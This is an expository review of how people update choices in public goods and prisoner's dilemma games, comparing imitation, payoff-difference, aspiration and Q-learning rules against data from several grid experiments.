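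People seem to be selective about whom they copy. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare cites a study in which five-year-olds tended to choose a food, drink or toy that they had seen a socially recognised person choose, and another in which chimpanzees preferred to imitate older, higher-ranking individuals. But these studies looked at recognition and rank rather than earnings, and neither concerned a social dilemma.

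The distinction between wealth and earnings matters because the visibly richer person may have earned less from the game. Suppose one member of a public goods group starts with 100, gives 20 and earns a net 20, while another starts with 50, gives 5 and earns a net 35. The first now has 120 and the second has 85. Someone who copies the richer person will give 20, although the person who gave 5 earned more. If rich people tend to give more because they can afford to, this error won't cancel out over many comparisons.

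Signs of who earns more may also reveal only large differences. In *Strategy Revision Phase with Payoff Threshold in the Public Goods Game*, Javarone and Singh (2023) simulated 10,000 players on a grid who followed the Fermi rule but tossed a coin whenever the payoff gap was below a threshold. This lowered cooperation when the multiplier was low or moderate. When players followed the local majority instead of tossing a coin, and the threshold was the average payoff gap, cooperation rose. A model with exact payoffs may therefore be a poor substitute for one with rough signs, and the result depends on what people do when they can't tell who is ahead.

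The other reply is that a payoff-difference rule only has to hold on average. Individuals may misjudge, hesitate or copy the wrong person, as long as better actions become more common overall. The mathematics supports this when errors are unrelated to the action and the probability of copying rises linearly with the payoff difference. The argument is weaker if some people follow a different rule. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up* shows that in certain games, even a very small chance of using a second learning rule can lead a population to a different equilibrium.

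Schlag's own work contains what may be a better defence, though it rescues the replicator equation and not the payoff-difference rule. In a variant that he calls proportional reviewing, a player considers only her own payoff when deciding whether to switch. She copies the person she observes with probability

(highest possible payoff − own payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

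In the public goods game, a player copies with probability 24/36 after earning 20 and 9/36 after earning 35. The difference is 15/36, the same as under proportional imitation, and a large population again approximately follows the replicator equation. The rule uses a player's own payoff and another player's action, but not the other player's payoff, so it is neither purely action-based nor an own-payoff rule.

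This also means that changes in a population's behavior can't establish that its members compare earnings, however closely those changes fit the replicator equation. To support the argument from visible signs, evidence from individual choices would need to show that the signs track earnings from the activity in question, that people can connect them with the action responsible, and that people copy those who succeed more often than those who did the same thing and failed. An experimenter could test the last point by giving players badges that indicate high earnings but are sometimes wrong, with the errors assigned at random. If players copy an action more often when someone who used it was wrongly given a badge, they are responding to the sign.

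## The case for learning from one's own payoffs

A player who cannot see what others do or earn can still learn from her own actions and payoffs. She can repeat an action that has brought high payoffs and try something else if its payoffs have been low. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach, which is called reinforcement learning.

Own-payoff rules work where the other two kinds can't. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* that these rules suit people who can't get information about others, don't trust it, or would have to pay too much for it. People also want to know their own results. Kovářík and colleagues' participants bought information about their own payoffs far more often than about their neighbours' payoffs. But they bought information about their neighbours' actions at least as often as about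 their own payoffs, so the experiment doesn't favour own-payoff rules over action-based ones.

### Aspiration levels and the Bush–Mosteller rule

A player needs a benchmark to judge whether an action has paid well. In many models this is an aspiration level, the payoff she regards as good enough. In the simplest version, she repeats her last action if she earned more than this level and switches if she earned less. With an aspiration level of 25 in the standard public goods game, she would repeat a contribution that earned 30 and change one that earned 20.

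The Bush–Mosteller rule, which dates from 1955, makes this response gradual. Let p be the player's probability of cooperating and A her aspiration level. In a common version of the rule, her satisfaction with the last round is

s = tanh(β × (payoff − A)).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and β is the player's sensitivity to the gap between her payoff and her aspiration. She is satisfied if s is positive and dissatisfied if it is negative. Her new probability of cooperating depends on what she did.

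| Last action | If satisfied | If dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

All four formulas make the last action more likely after a satisfying payoff and less likely after a disappointing one. The factors p and 1 − p keep the probability between 0 and 1.

Take a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where a player's payoff is her average over four neighbours. She cooperates with probability p = 0.5, her aspiration level is A = 0.5, and β = 0.4. If she and two of her neighbours cooperate, she earns (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5. This is 1 more than her aspiration level, so s = tanh(0.4) = 0.38, and her probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. The neighbours' choices affect this calculation only through her payoff.

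Theorists also like aspiration rules because the rules' predictions depend less on the details of a model. Zhou and colleagues proved that when payoffs only slightly affect choices, cooperation is more common than defection if R + S > T + P, on any network and with any mix of aspiration levels. A prisoner's dilemma never meets this condition, because T > R and P > S, but they found that cooperation can still do well there if players aspire to more when they defect.

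### Q-learning

A player who uses Q-learning keeps a score for each action and normally picks the action with the highest score, but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring. After each round she updates the score of the action she took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score available next).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the player values future payoffs. With γ = 0, the score is an average of past payoffs that gives more weight to recent ones. In that case, if α = 0.1 and a contribution with a score of 24 earns 20, its new score is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 20 = 23.6. The other scores stay the same, so the player learns nothing about actions she didn't try.

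Q-learners can keep separate scores for different situations, or states, and whether Q-learning is an own-payoff rule depends on how those states are defined. It is one if the state is the player's own last action, as in many early models. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the state as the number of neighbours who cooperated. Its players learn from their own payoffs, but use others' actions to decide which scores to consult. They become more inclined to cooperate as more of their neighbours do, although nobody programmed them to be conditional cooperators.

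Even without states, Q-learners can appear to respond to each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learning algorithms with no memory of past play played a family of prisoner's dilemmas. When mutual cooperation was profitable enough, they cooperated much of the time, with spells of defection in between. When both defected, the score for defecting soon fell, and they went back to cooperating. This pattern can look like punishment followed by reconciliation, but the algorithms couldn't retaliate because they kept no record of each other's moves.

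### Why this learning is slow

In the standard public goods game, a player gains 0.6 for each unit she cuts from her own contribution, and her payoff rises or falls by 0.4 for each unit a groupmate adds or cuts. Suppose she gives 5 less than last time and the other three together give 8 less. She gains 3 from her own cut but loses 3.2 from theirs, so she is 0.2 worse off and may conclude that giving less was a mistake. Her gain disappears whenever the others together cut their contributions by at least 1.5 times as much as she does.

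A general decline in contributions is particularly misleading. If all four players give 5 less, each sees her payoff fall by 3, although it would have fallen by 6 if she alone had not cut her contribution.

Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure the difficulty by the share of the range of possible payoffs that is under a player's own control. With N players and a marginal return of m below 1, this is

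influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(N − 1)).

In the standard game, a player's influence over her own payoff is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. She can change her payoff by up to 12, and her groupmates can change it by up to 24. With twelve players and the same marginal return, her influence falls to 0.12. With three players and a marginal return of 0.8, it is 0.11, because contributing lowers her payoff so little that she hardly notices.

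People do learn under these conditions if they have enough time. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) asked participants to put up to 20 virtual coins per round into a "black box" that would return an uncertain amount. The box was a public goods game with computer players who contributed at random, so participants had nobody to copy or reward. In groups of three with a marginal return of 0.4, participants put in an average of 4.7 coins in the sixteenth and last round. In groups of twelve they still put in 9.7, about what random choice would give. Those who played 40 rounds in groups of twelve got down to 5.4. Burton-Chellew and West think contributions also decline in ordinary public goods games because confused players learn what pays.

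### Learners who look like conditional cooperators

In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) simulated 100 players who followed the Bush–Mosteller rule on a ten-by-ten grid, with the payoffs from the example above. The game lasted 25 rounds. Each player started with p = 0.5 and did the opposite of what they intended 20 percent of the time. Players had no information about their neighbours' actions.

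The simulated players nevertheless showed moody conditional cooperation. They responded clearly to their neighbours after cooperating, but little or slightly negatively after defecting. The next table shows why, using the result of one update for a player with p = 0.5, A = 0.5 and β = 0.4, before any errors.

| Neighbours who cooperated | Payoff from cooperating | New p | Payoff from defecting | New p |
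|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

A player earns more when her neighbours cooperate, which makes her more inclined to repeat her last action, whether she cooperated or defected. The fall after defection is steep here because the player starts at p = 0.5, but players who have just defected usually have a lower p. From p = 0.15, the update lowers p to 0.12 if no neighbour cooperated and to 0.01 if all four did. This is fairly close to the line for Madrid players who had defected, which runs from 0.15 to 0.05.

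The match depends on the aspiration level A. Ezaki and colleagues found the moody pattern when β was not too small and A was between S and P, so that the payoff from being exploited fell below the aspiration level but the payoff from mutual defection did not. When A was between P and R, the payoff from mutual defection fell below it too. A player who had defected among defectors then became more likely to cooperate than one who had cooperated among defectors, which is the opposite of what people do. When A was below every possible payoff, every outcome exceeded the aspiration level and players hardly responded to their neighbours.

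Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved modest aspirations to protect themselves against those who always defect. Someone who is never content with mutual defection keeps going back to cooperation and being exploited. The simulations don't test this guess.

In the public goods game, the rule also needs a threshold for cooperation, because a contribution of 8 out of 20 is not clearly cooperation or defection. Ezaki and colleagues counted contributions above a chosen threshold as cooperative. The moody pattern appeared for thresholds from 10 to 40 percent of the endowment, but conditional cooperation was weak at 50 percent.

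Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, had already derived the moody pattern from reinforcement learning. But players in their model see how many neighbours cooperated and learn how strongly to respond. Ezaki and colleagues object that such players must show the moody pattern unless they always defect, so the model assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

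### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

The overlap goes beyond the Bush–Mosteller rule. Whether a player cooperates or defects, her average payoff rises with the share of her neighbours who cooperated, so if you know what she did, you can work out either the payoff or the share from the other. In the standard public goods game, you can do the same with her payoff and the others' total contribution.

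So you can rewrite any rule based on a player's own last action and payoff as a rule based on her last action and the share of neighbours who cooperated, and vice versa. The moody formula, for example, could describe people who watch their neighbours or people who never look at them and respond only to their own earnings. As long as the payoffs of the game stay the same, you can't tell the two apart from data on how choices depend on the last round, however much you have.

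Researchers can distinguish learning from payoffs from learning from others' actions by hiding one kind of information, by changing the payoffs, or by looking at the effects of earlier rounds. For example, if a random bonus makes a player more likely to repeat her action, she is responding to her payoff, since the bonus gives her no information about what her neighbours did. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) treats this as a general problem of designing experiments to distinguish among several models, including a reinforcement learning model.

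### A test with human players

*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) compared the rules on data from 200 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half kept the same partners throughout each game, and the other half got new partners every round.

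Players of either game started each round with 25 yen. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could keep it all or pay 15 yen to give each of the other three players 10. In the public goods game, they could contribute any whole number of yen, with the usual multiplier of 1.6. Someone who contributed all 25 yen got 10 back and gave 10 to each of the others, so the prisoner's dilemma was the public goods game with only two choices, contributing everything or nothing.

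Horita and colleagues fitted two action-based models, plain and moody conditional cooperation, and two own-payoff models, the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev rules. The Roth–Erev rule scores actions by what they have earned and makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

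| Game | Plain | Moody | Bush–Mosteller | Roth–Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, same partners | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, new partners | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, same partners | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, new partners | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

Plain conditional cooperation did worst in all four cases. The own-payoff rules beat the moody rule in three of them, but the moody rule won in the public goods game with fixed partners, the standard design. The models also differed less in average prediction error than in these numbers. The own-payoff rules had clearly smaller errors than the moody rule only in the prisoner's dilemma with new partners, where people hardly responded to others.

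One own-payoff rule, directional learning, fitted the public goods data worse than all four models in the table. Under this rule, a player who raises her contribution and earns more will raise it again, and one who raises it and earns less will lower it. An earlier study by Burton-Chellew, Nax and West had found support for the rule, and Horita and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to different statistical methods.

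The students were moody in a different way from the players in earlier experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, they cooperated more when others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. Their own last action affected how much they cooperated overall, but not how strongly they responded to others. In the public goods game, both high and low contributors gave more after others had given more, although with fixed partners the high contributors responded more strongly.

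The fitted aspiration levels were below the lowest possible payoff, which is a problem for the explanation that Ezaki and colleagues gave. According to the model, the students were satisfied with every outcome, so being exploited still encouraged them to cooperate, only less strongly. In the earlier simulations, aspirations this low mostly eliminated the moody pattern.

A satisfied defector's p also falls with each update, and by more if others cooperated. The rule therefore can't directly produce the rise in cooperation that Horita and colleagues observed after defection. Yet they report that simulations of the fitted models reproduced the human pattern. If so, the rise must come from differences in p that built up earlier. For example, members of a successful group may have become used to cooperating and soon returned to it after a single defection.

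A player who is satisfied with every outcome strengthens whatever she does, so the fitted Bush–Mosteller rule partly describes habit. This may have helped it beat the moody rule. Each model used one set of parameters for all 100 people in a treatment, and the moody rule uses only the previous round. It therefore makes the same prediction for a habitual cooperator and a habitual defector if they saw and did the same thing in that round, whereas the Bush–Mosteller predictions gradually come to reflect each player's habit. The comparison would be fairer if the moody rule had a longer memory or separate parameters for each person.

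The students also saw everyone's choices and earnings, and Horita and colleagues didn't fit any payoff-difference rule. Their results show that the students' own payoffs are enough to predict their choices about as well as others' actions do, but the students may still have used the other information on their screens.

### Mixed rules and frequent switching

People may well use more than one kind of information. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains behavior in large prisoner's dilemma experiments by modeling players who care about both their own gain and conformity to a norm. The model gives equal weight to learning from one's own payoffs and to forming beliefs about others. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which combining the two kinds of learning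 fitted data better than using either alone.

They also point out that money may not be the only reward. If a player's satisfaction depends on whether she got a fair share, she needs to know what others gave or earned, so her rule is no longer an own-payoff rule.

Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games and classified 21.4 percent of the people as "Switchers", who went back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Switchers' contributions were only weakly correlated with what others gave (0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else). The researchers argue that reinforcement learning doesn't explain such abrupt changes, because it adjusts behaviour gradually.

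That is true of learners who are easily satisfied, but not of all aspiration learners. In the simulations by Ezaki and colleagues, players with an aspiration level above about 2 were satisfied with defecting only if at least two of their four neighbours cooperated, and with cooperating only if at least three did, so they switched often. Switchers made up 41 percent of participants in 7-round games, 34 percent in 10-round games, 10 percent in 20-round games and 0 percent in 30-round games. People may switch less as they gain experience, though the games of different lengths came from different experiments.

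## Which rule fits when players see both actions and earnings

In three prisoner's dilemma experiments on grids, players saw each neighbour's action and earnings after every round, so they could have followed either an action-based or a payoff-difference rule. Researchers could then check which kind of information better predicted a player's next choice.

### The Plön experiment

Traulsen and colleagues designed the experiment in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* to measure people's update rule instead of assuming one. Later papers name the experiment after Plön, where the research group worked, but the participants were 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn. They played 25 rounds in groups of 16, on a four-by-four grid where everyone had four neighbours. With each neighbour, a player earned 40 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 10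 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other ten the computer moved everyone to a new position every round.

The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions after the first round. At the start, 62 percent of decisions agreed with imitate-the-best. The share that disagreed, initially 38 percent, shrank by roughly 4 percent a round, which implies that agreement averaged about 75 percent over the game and reached about 84 percent at the end. The 62 percent that Zheng and colleagues cite therefore applies only to the start of the game.

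Some of this agreement is accidental, and Traulsen and colleagues allowed for that in their simulations. If 38 percent of choices go against the rule at the start and random choices split evenly, another 38 percent agree with it by chance, leaving 24 percent as real imitation. The same calculation gives about 69 percent real imitation by the last decision. That figure is probably too high because defection usually earned the most, so a player who simply preferred to defect would agree with the rule far more than half the time.

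Neighbourhoods where everyone had done the same thing give better evidence of random exploration. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 28 percent of the time, though this happened only 45 times. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation in 25 percent of 1,400 cases. A rule that only copies neighbours cannot explain these switches, because no neighbour had taken the other action. Helbing and Yu argue in their commentary *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) that such exploration prevents cooperation from surviving among neighbours, at least over the time spans an experiment can cover.

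Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule. They couldn't tell which neighbour a player had looked at, so they used the best-earning neighbour who had taken the opposite action. The further ahead that neighbour was, the more likely the player was to switch. But cooperators and defectors followed different curves. At equal earnings, the fitted probability of switching was 0.53 for a cooperator and 0.31 for a defector. The Fermi rule can't produce this difference, because it uses only the gap in earnings.

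Players were most likely to cooperate when all four of their neighbours had cooperated, even though defecting would then have earned them the most. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that people copy common actions as well as successful ones.

### The Madrid experiment and the moody pattern

Grujić and colleagues modelled their 2010 experiment in Madrid on a well-known simulation by Nowak and May, in which cooperation survived on a grid when players imitated their most successful neighbour. They placed 169 engineering students on a 13-by-13 grid. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

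More than half the players cooperated at first, but cooperation fell to around 20 percent. Grujić and colleagues then simulated imitate-the-best on a grid of the same size with the same payoffs. Depending on the starting positions, the simulations ended with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, never with the low but steady level that the human players reached.

Sorting decisions by the player's own last action and the number of neighbours who had cooperated revealed the moody pattern. The values given earlier for the moody rule come from the second period with fixed neighbours. In the first period, the response to others was much weaker. The probability that a cooperator would cooperate again rose only from 0.44 when no neighbour had cooperated to 0.61 when all eight had.

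Many players hardly responded to their neighbours. In the first period, Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators and 41 as always or mostly defecting. In the last period, the numbers were 91 and 69. A simulation in which everyone followed the same moody rule matched the overall level of cooperation, but it produced too narrow a spread of earnings and too few stubborn players. Adding the other types corrected both problems.

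This mixture could also create some of the moody pattern. Suppose half the players always defect, while the other half cooperate with a probability equal to the share of neighbours who cooperated, regardless of their own previous move. All decisions that follow cooperation come from the responsive half, but many that follow defection come from players who never respond. In the combined data, players seem to respond strongly after cooperating and weakly after defecting, although no individual is moody. However, the pattern remained when Grujić and colleagues looked only at conditional cooperators. As more neighbours cooperated, these players' probability of cooperating rose from 0.41 to 0.66 if they had just cooperated, but stayed at about 0.26 if they had just defected. Smaller differences between people might still explain part of this.

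Grujić and colleagues also considered whether players had learned to defect, or had given up on cooperation for good after a disappointment. In either case, players who had just cooperated should have become less likely to cooperate again as the game went on. But they were about as likely to do so in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20.

### Fixed and reshuffled neighbours

In Madrid, the conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation when their neighbours changed every round. Grujić and colleagues took this as a sign of direct reciprocity, in which people return cooperation to those they will meet again but have no reason to do so with strangers.

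The Plön data suggest otherwise. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) compared the 15 groups whose neighbours stayed fixed with the ten whose neighbours changed. Cooperation began at about 70 percent in both treatments and declined at similar rates. Players also seemed to update in the same way. They showed the moody pattern in both, and neither the fitted Fermi curve nor the amount of exploration differed significantly.

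Players with changing neighbours knew what their last neighbours had done, but nothing about the people they would face next. If they still cooperated more after meeting cooperators, they weren't repaying anyone in particular. They may have been forming an expectation about the whole group, which had only 16 members, or reacting to what they had just earned.

The results may conflict because the Plön groups with changing neighbours were new to the game, whereas the Madrid players had just spent 47 rounds watching cooperation decline. This makes the Plön comparison cleaner, although it can't rule out a small difference between the treatments.

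### The Zaragoza experiment

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger experiment with 1,229 students from 42 high schools around Zaragoza. Of these, 625 played on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an irregular network with between two and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were the same as in Madrid. On the irregular network, players with more neighbours could earn more, so the screen showed each neighbour's earnings adjusted for the number of connections.

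Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent on both networks. Players again showed the moody pattern, and the largest payoff difference they could see in their neighbourhood didn't predict whether they would cooperate next.

The moody result may partly reflect the experiment's procedure. If players did not choose within 20 seconds, the computer chose for them, repeating their last action 90 percent of the time. The computer made about 10 percent of all choices. If these were spread evenly across players, they alone would make the probability of cooperating 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08 higher after cooperation than after defection. On the grid, the fitted difference was 0.11 when no neighbour had cooperated and 0.38 when all four had. The automatic choices could therefore explain most of the effect of a player's own last action when no neighbour had cooperated, but not when all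 four had. The computer chose for players far less often in Madrid.

### Comparing the three experiments

In their 2014 re-analysis, Grujić and colleagues applied the same tests to the data from all three grids. They used only the rounds with fixed neighbours and, for Madrid, only the first period of such rounds.

| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 240 | 169 | 625 |
| Grid | 15 of 4 × 4 | 13 × 13 | 25 × 25 |
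| Neighbours per player | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47 | 52 |
| T, R, P, S | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |

(The original Zaragoza paper gives 51 rounds.) In each experiment, 55 to 70 percent of players cooperated at first, and cooperation then dropped quickly to between 15 and 35 percent. Plön had the highest starting level and the lowest final one. In all three experiments, people who cooperated more earned less, and a player who always defected could earn twice as much as one who always cooperated.

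The next table shows the moody pattern in each experiment, based on the straight lines the researchers fitted. The first number in each cell is the probability of cooperating if no neighbour had cooperated, and the second is the probability if all had.

| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Plön | 0.20 to 0.55 | 0.22 to 0.14 |
| Madrid, first period | 0.44 to 0.61 | 0.23 to 0.12 |
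| Zaragoza grid | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.20 |

The effects have the same direction in all three experiments but differ in size. In Plön, a cooperator surrounded by defectors was no more likely to cooperate in the next round than a defector in the same position. In Madrid, the cooperator was about twice as likely to do so as the defector. The three experiments therefore support a general pattern more than a particular rule.

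### Testing imitate-the-best by shuffling positions

The re-analysis tests imitate-the-best in four steps:

1. For every decision, find who earned the most in the last round among the player and her neighbours.
2. Check whether the player's next action is the same as that person's last action, and work out how often this happens.
3. Move all the players to random positions on the grid, but keep each player's sequence of actions. A player's new neighbours are then mostly people whose actions she never saw, so she can't have been copying them.
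4. Calculate the earnings and the agreement again for the new positions, repeat this 1,000 times, and compare the results with the real data.

Players' choices matched the best earner's action in 63 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the experiment. Shuffled data gave similar results, so these match rates do not strongly support imitate-the-best. In the first Madrid period, agreement was 71.49 percent in the real data and averaged 71.45 percent in the shuffled grids.

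Agreement is high even without copying because one of the two actions is both more common and usually more profitable. Suppose defection is the best earner's action 95 percent of the time, and players defect 75 percent of the time without looking at anyone. They will match the best earner with probability

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725,

which is within the range that Grujić and colleagues found. In the Plön data, the level of defection and the level of apparent imitation were almost identical.

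For the same reason, even substantial copying would barely show. If players in this example imitated the best earner in a fifth of their choices and ignored their neighbours in the rest, agreement would exceed the shuffled figure by 2 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 2 percentage points. The test is informative only when the best earner sometimes cooperates, and here that happens in one case out of 20.

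The Madrid test was precise enough to detect an effect of this size, because the shuffled results had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. Few of the Madrid players' choices can have been real imitation, unless the best earner there almost never cooperated. None of the players claimed in their questionnaires to have copied the best-earning neighbour either, but this is weaker evidence because they were asked whether they had considered their neighbours' actions and not whether they had considered earnings.

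The result for Plön is less clear. In the 2012 paper, Grujić and colleagues shuffled the Plön data 10,000 times and found slightly more agreement in the real data than expected by chance (p = 0.001 with fixed neighbours and 0.028 with changing ones). The 2014 re-analysis found no significant evidence of imitation in any of the experiments. It compared the real and shuffled distributions of how often individual players agreed with the best earner and found them similar, but a small excess is easy to miss in that comparison.

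The excess in Plön could come from conditional cooperation rather than imitation. When a player and all her neighbours have cooperated, the best earner must be a cooperator. Conditional cooperators are especially likely to cooperate in that situation, so they match the best earner more often than chance without looking at anyone's earnings.

Grujić and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't strictly rule out imitate-the-best. Some people may have copied high earners some of the time. But the analysis does exclude the version in which everyone always follows the rule, because agreement with the rule would then be 100 percent. That version sustained cooperation in Nowak and May's simulation.

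### Testing the Fermi rule

To test the Fermi rule, Grujić and colleagues again used the difference between a player's earnings and those of the best-earning neighbour who had chosen the opposite action. The Fermi curve fitted the data well in Plön but not in Madrid or Zaragoza.

They suspected that even the good fit was misleading. Cooperators usually see a defector who earned more than they did, while defectors usually see a cooperator who earned less. The fitted moody lines for Plön give cooperators a switching probability between 0.45 and 0.80, and defectors one between 0.14 and 0.22. If we plot the decisions against how much more the other player earned, the defectors are mostly on the left and the cooperators mostly on the right. Switching therefore becomes more common from left to right, as the Fermi rule predicts, even if nobody compared earnings.

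Grujić and colleagues therefore divided the Plön decisions by how many of the four neighbours had cooperated, and looked at cooperators and defectors separately. Within these groups, the gap in earnings no longer visibly affected switching. Nearly all the results were within the range that the shuffled data produced.

This is better evidence against payoff-difference rules than the imitation test. Players in the same group had taken the same action against the same number of cooperators, so they had earned the same amount. The gap between their earnings and their neighbours' varied only with what the neighbours had earned. If players had been comparing earnings, those with more successful neighbours should have switched more often.

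Two things could still hide a real effect. Dividing the data into groups leaves fewer decisions in each, which makes the estimates less precise. The Fermi rule also assumes that a player looks at one random neighbour, not at the best earner among those who did the opposite. If players looked at someone other than that best earner, the measured gap would be only loosely related to the one they reacted to, and its effect would seem smaller.

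Simulations support the same conclusion. Grujić and colleagues simulated players who followed the moody rule, and the results resembled the Fermi curve. The moody pattern didn't appear when they simulated players who followed the Fermi rule with the values from Plön. Of the two rules, therefore, only the moody rule can explain both patterns.

### What the support for the moody rule leaves open

The shuffling test supports the claim that people responded to something in their neighbourhood. With shuffled positions, the number of cooperating neighbours no longer predicted a player's next action. In the Plön data a small trace remained at first, but it disappeared when Grujić and colleagues left out the first two rounds. (Everyone cooperated more in those rounds, so even unrelated players seemed to respond to each other.)

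The test can't confirm that a player's own last action matters in itself. Shuffling leaves each player's sequence of actions intact, so cooperation remains more likely after cooperation than after defection. Moodiness would produce this difference, but so would habit or a mix of people who usually cooperate and people who usually defect.

The moody pattern also doesn't show that players were responding to actions, because reinforcement learning can produce it too, as *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* argues. Grouping the decisions can't separate these explanations, because the neighbours' actions and the player's own payoff are both constant within each group.

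Other models can also fit the same data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, for example, reproduces two features of the Zaragoza results. Grujić and colleagues compared only three rules, and they claim that the moody rule is the most compatible of the three.

All these analyses infer what players paid attention to from what they did next, and all players saw the same kinds of information. Grujić and Lenaerts later ran a more direct test by hiding the neighbours' earnings from some players.

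## What changes when others' earnings are shown

Grujić and Lenaerts recruited 144 people, mostly students at two universities in Brussels. In five sessions, 80 players saw each neighbour's action and earnings after every round. In the other four sessions, 64 players saw each neighbour's action but not the neighbour's earnings. All players saw their own earnings. Each session had 16 players, who kept the same neighbours for 50 rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be. The two actions were called blue and yellow, so the instructions did not hint that one was cooperative.

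If people ignore what others earn, players should behave the same way in both treatments.

### Switching and overall cooperation

Cooperation began at about 50 percent in both treatments and fell to around 30 percent after roughly ten rounds. Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference between the treatments in how often individual players cooperated (p = 0.60) or in total earnings (p = 0.13).

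Players did differ in when they switched. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a player will change her action from one round to the next. The main predictor is the payoff gap, which is how much more her neighbours earned than she did. Their estimates come to

log-odds of switching with earnings hidden = −0.879 + 0.0265 × gap

log-odds of switching with earnings shown = −0.892 + 0.0644 × gap.

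The difference between the two slopes is the interaction coefficient, 0.038. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose a player and only one of her neighbours cooperated, so she earned 5. A defecting neighbour who met two cooperators, including her, earned 14, which is 9 more. If she can't see that neighbour's earnings, her log-odds of switching are −0.64, a probability of 0.34. If she can see them, the log-odds rise to −0.31 and the probability to 0.42.

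| Neighbour's earnings minus own | Switches if earnings are hidden | Switches if earnings are shown |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Players in the middle column could not see the gap, yet they switched more often when it was large. They may have reacted to their own low earnings or to the number of defectors around them, both of which tend to accompany a large gap. The 2014 re-analysis of the earlier grid experiments suggested that such side effects could be mistaken for imitation. Here we can see how large they are, since the slope with hidden earnings is about two fifths of the slope with shown earnings. A researcher who had only the second treatment would attribute that entire slope to players comparing earnings.

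More switching does not necessarily mean less cooperation. Let l be the probability that a cooperator switches to defection, and r the probability that a defector switches to cooperation. Cooperation stops changing when equal numbers switch in each direction, which happens when the share of cooperators is

c = r / (r + l).

If showing earnings doubled both l and r, people would change their minds twice as often, but the level of cooperation would stay the same.

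The fitted probabilities don't follow that pattern, however. Cooperators usually earn less than their defecting neighbours. If the gap is 9 for every cooperator and −9 for every defector, cooperation settles at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.34), or about 42 percent, when earnings are hidden, and at 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.42), or about 31 percent, when they are shown. Showing earnings lowers cooperation because it makes cooperators more likely to defect and defectors less likely to start cooperating again.

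This calculation is rough, but another of Grujić and Lenaerts' regressions gives a fairly similar result. It predicts each decision from the round and the treatment, and its estimates imply that in round 25 about 40 percent of players cooperate if earnings are hidden and 33 percent if they are shown. That difference is highly significant in the regression.

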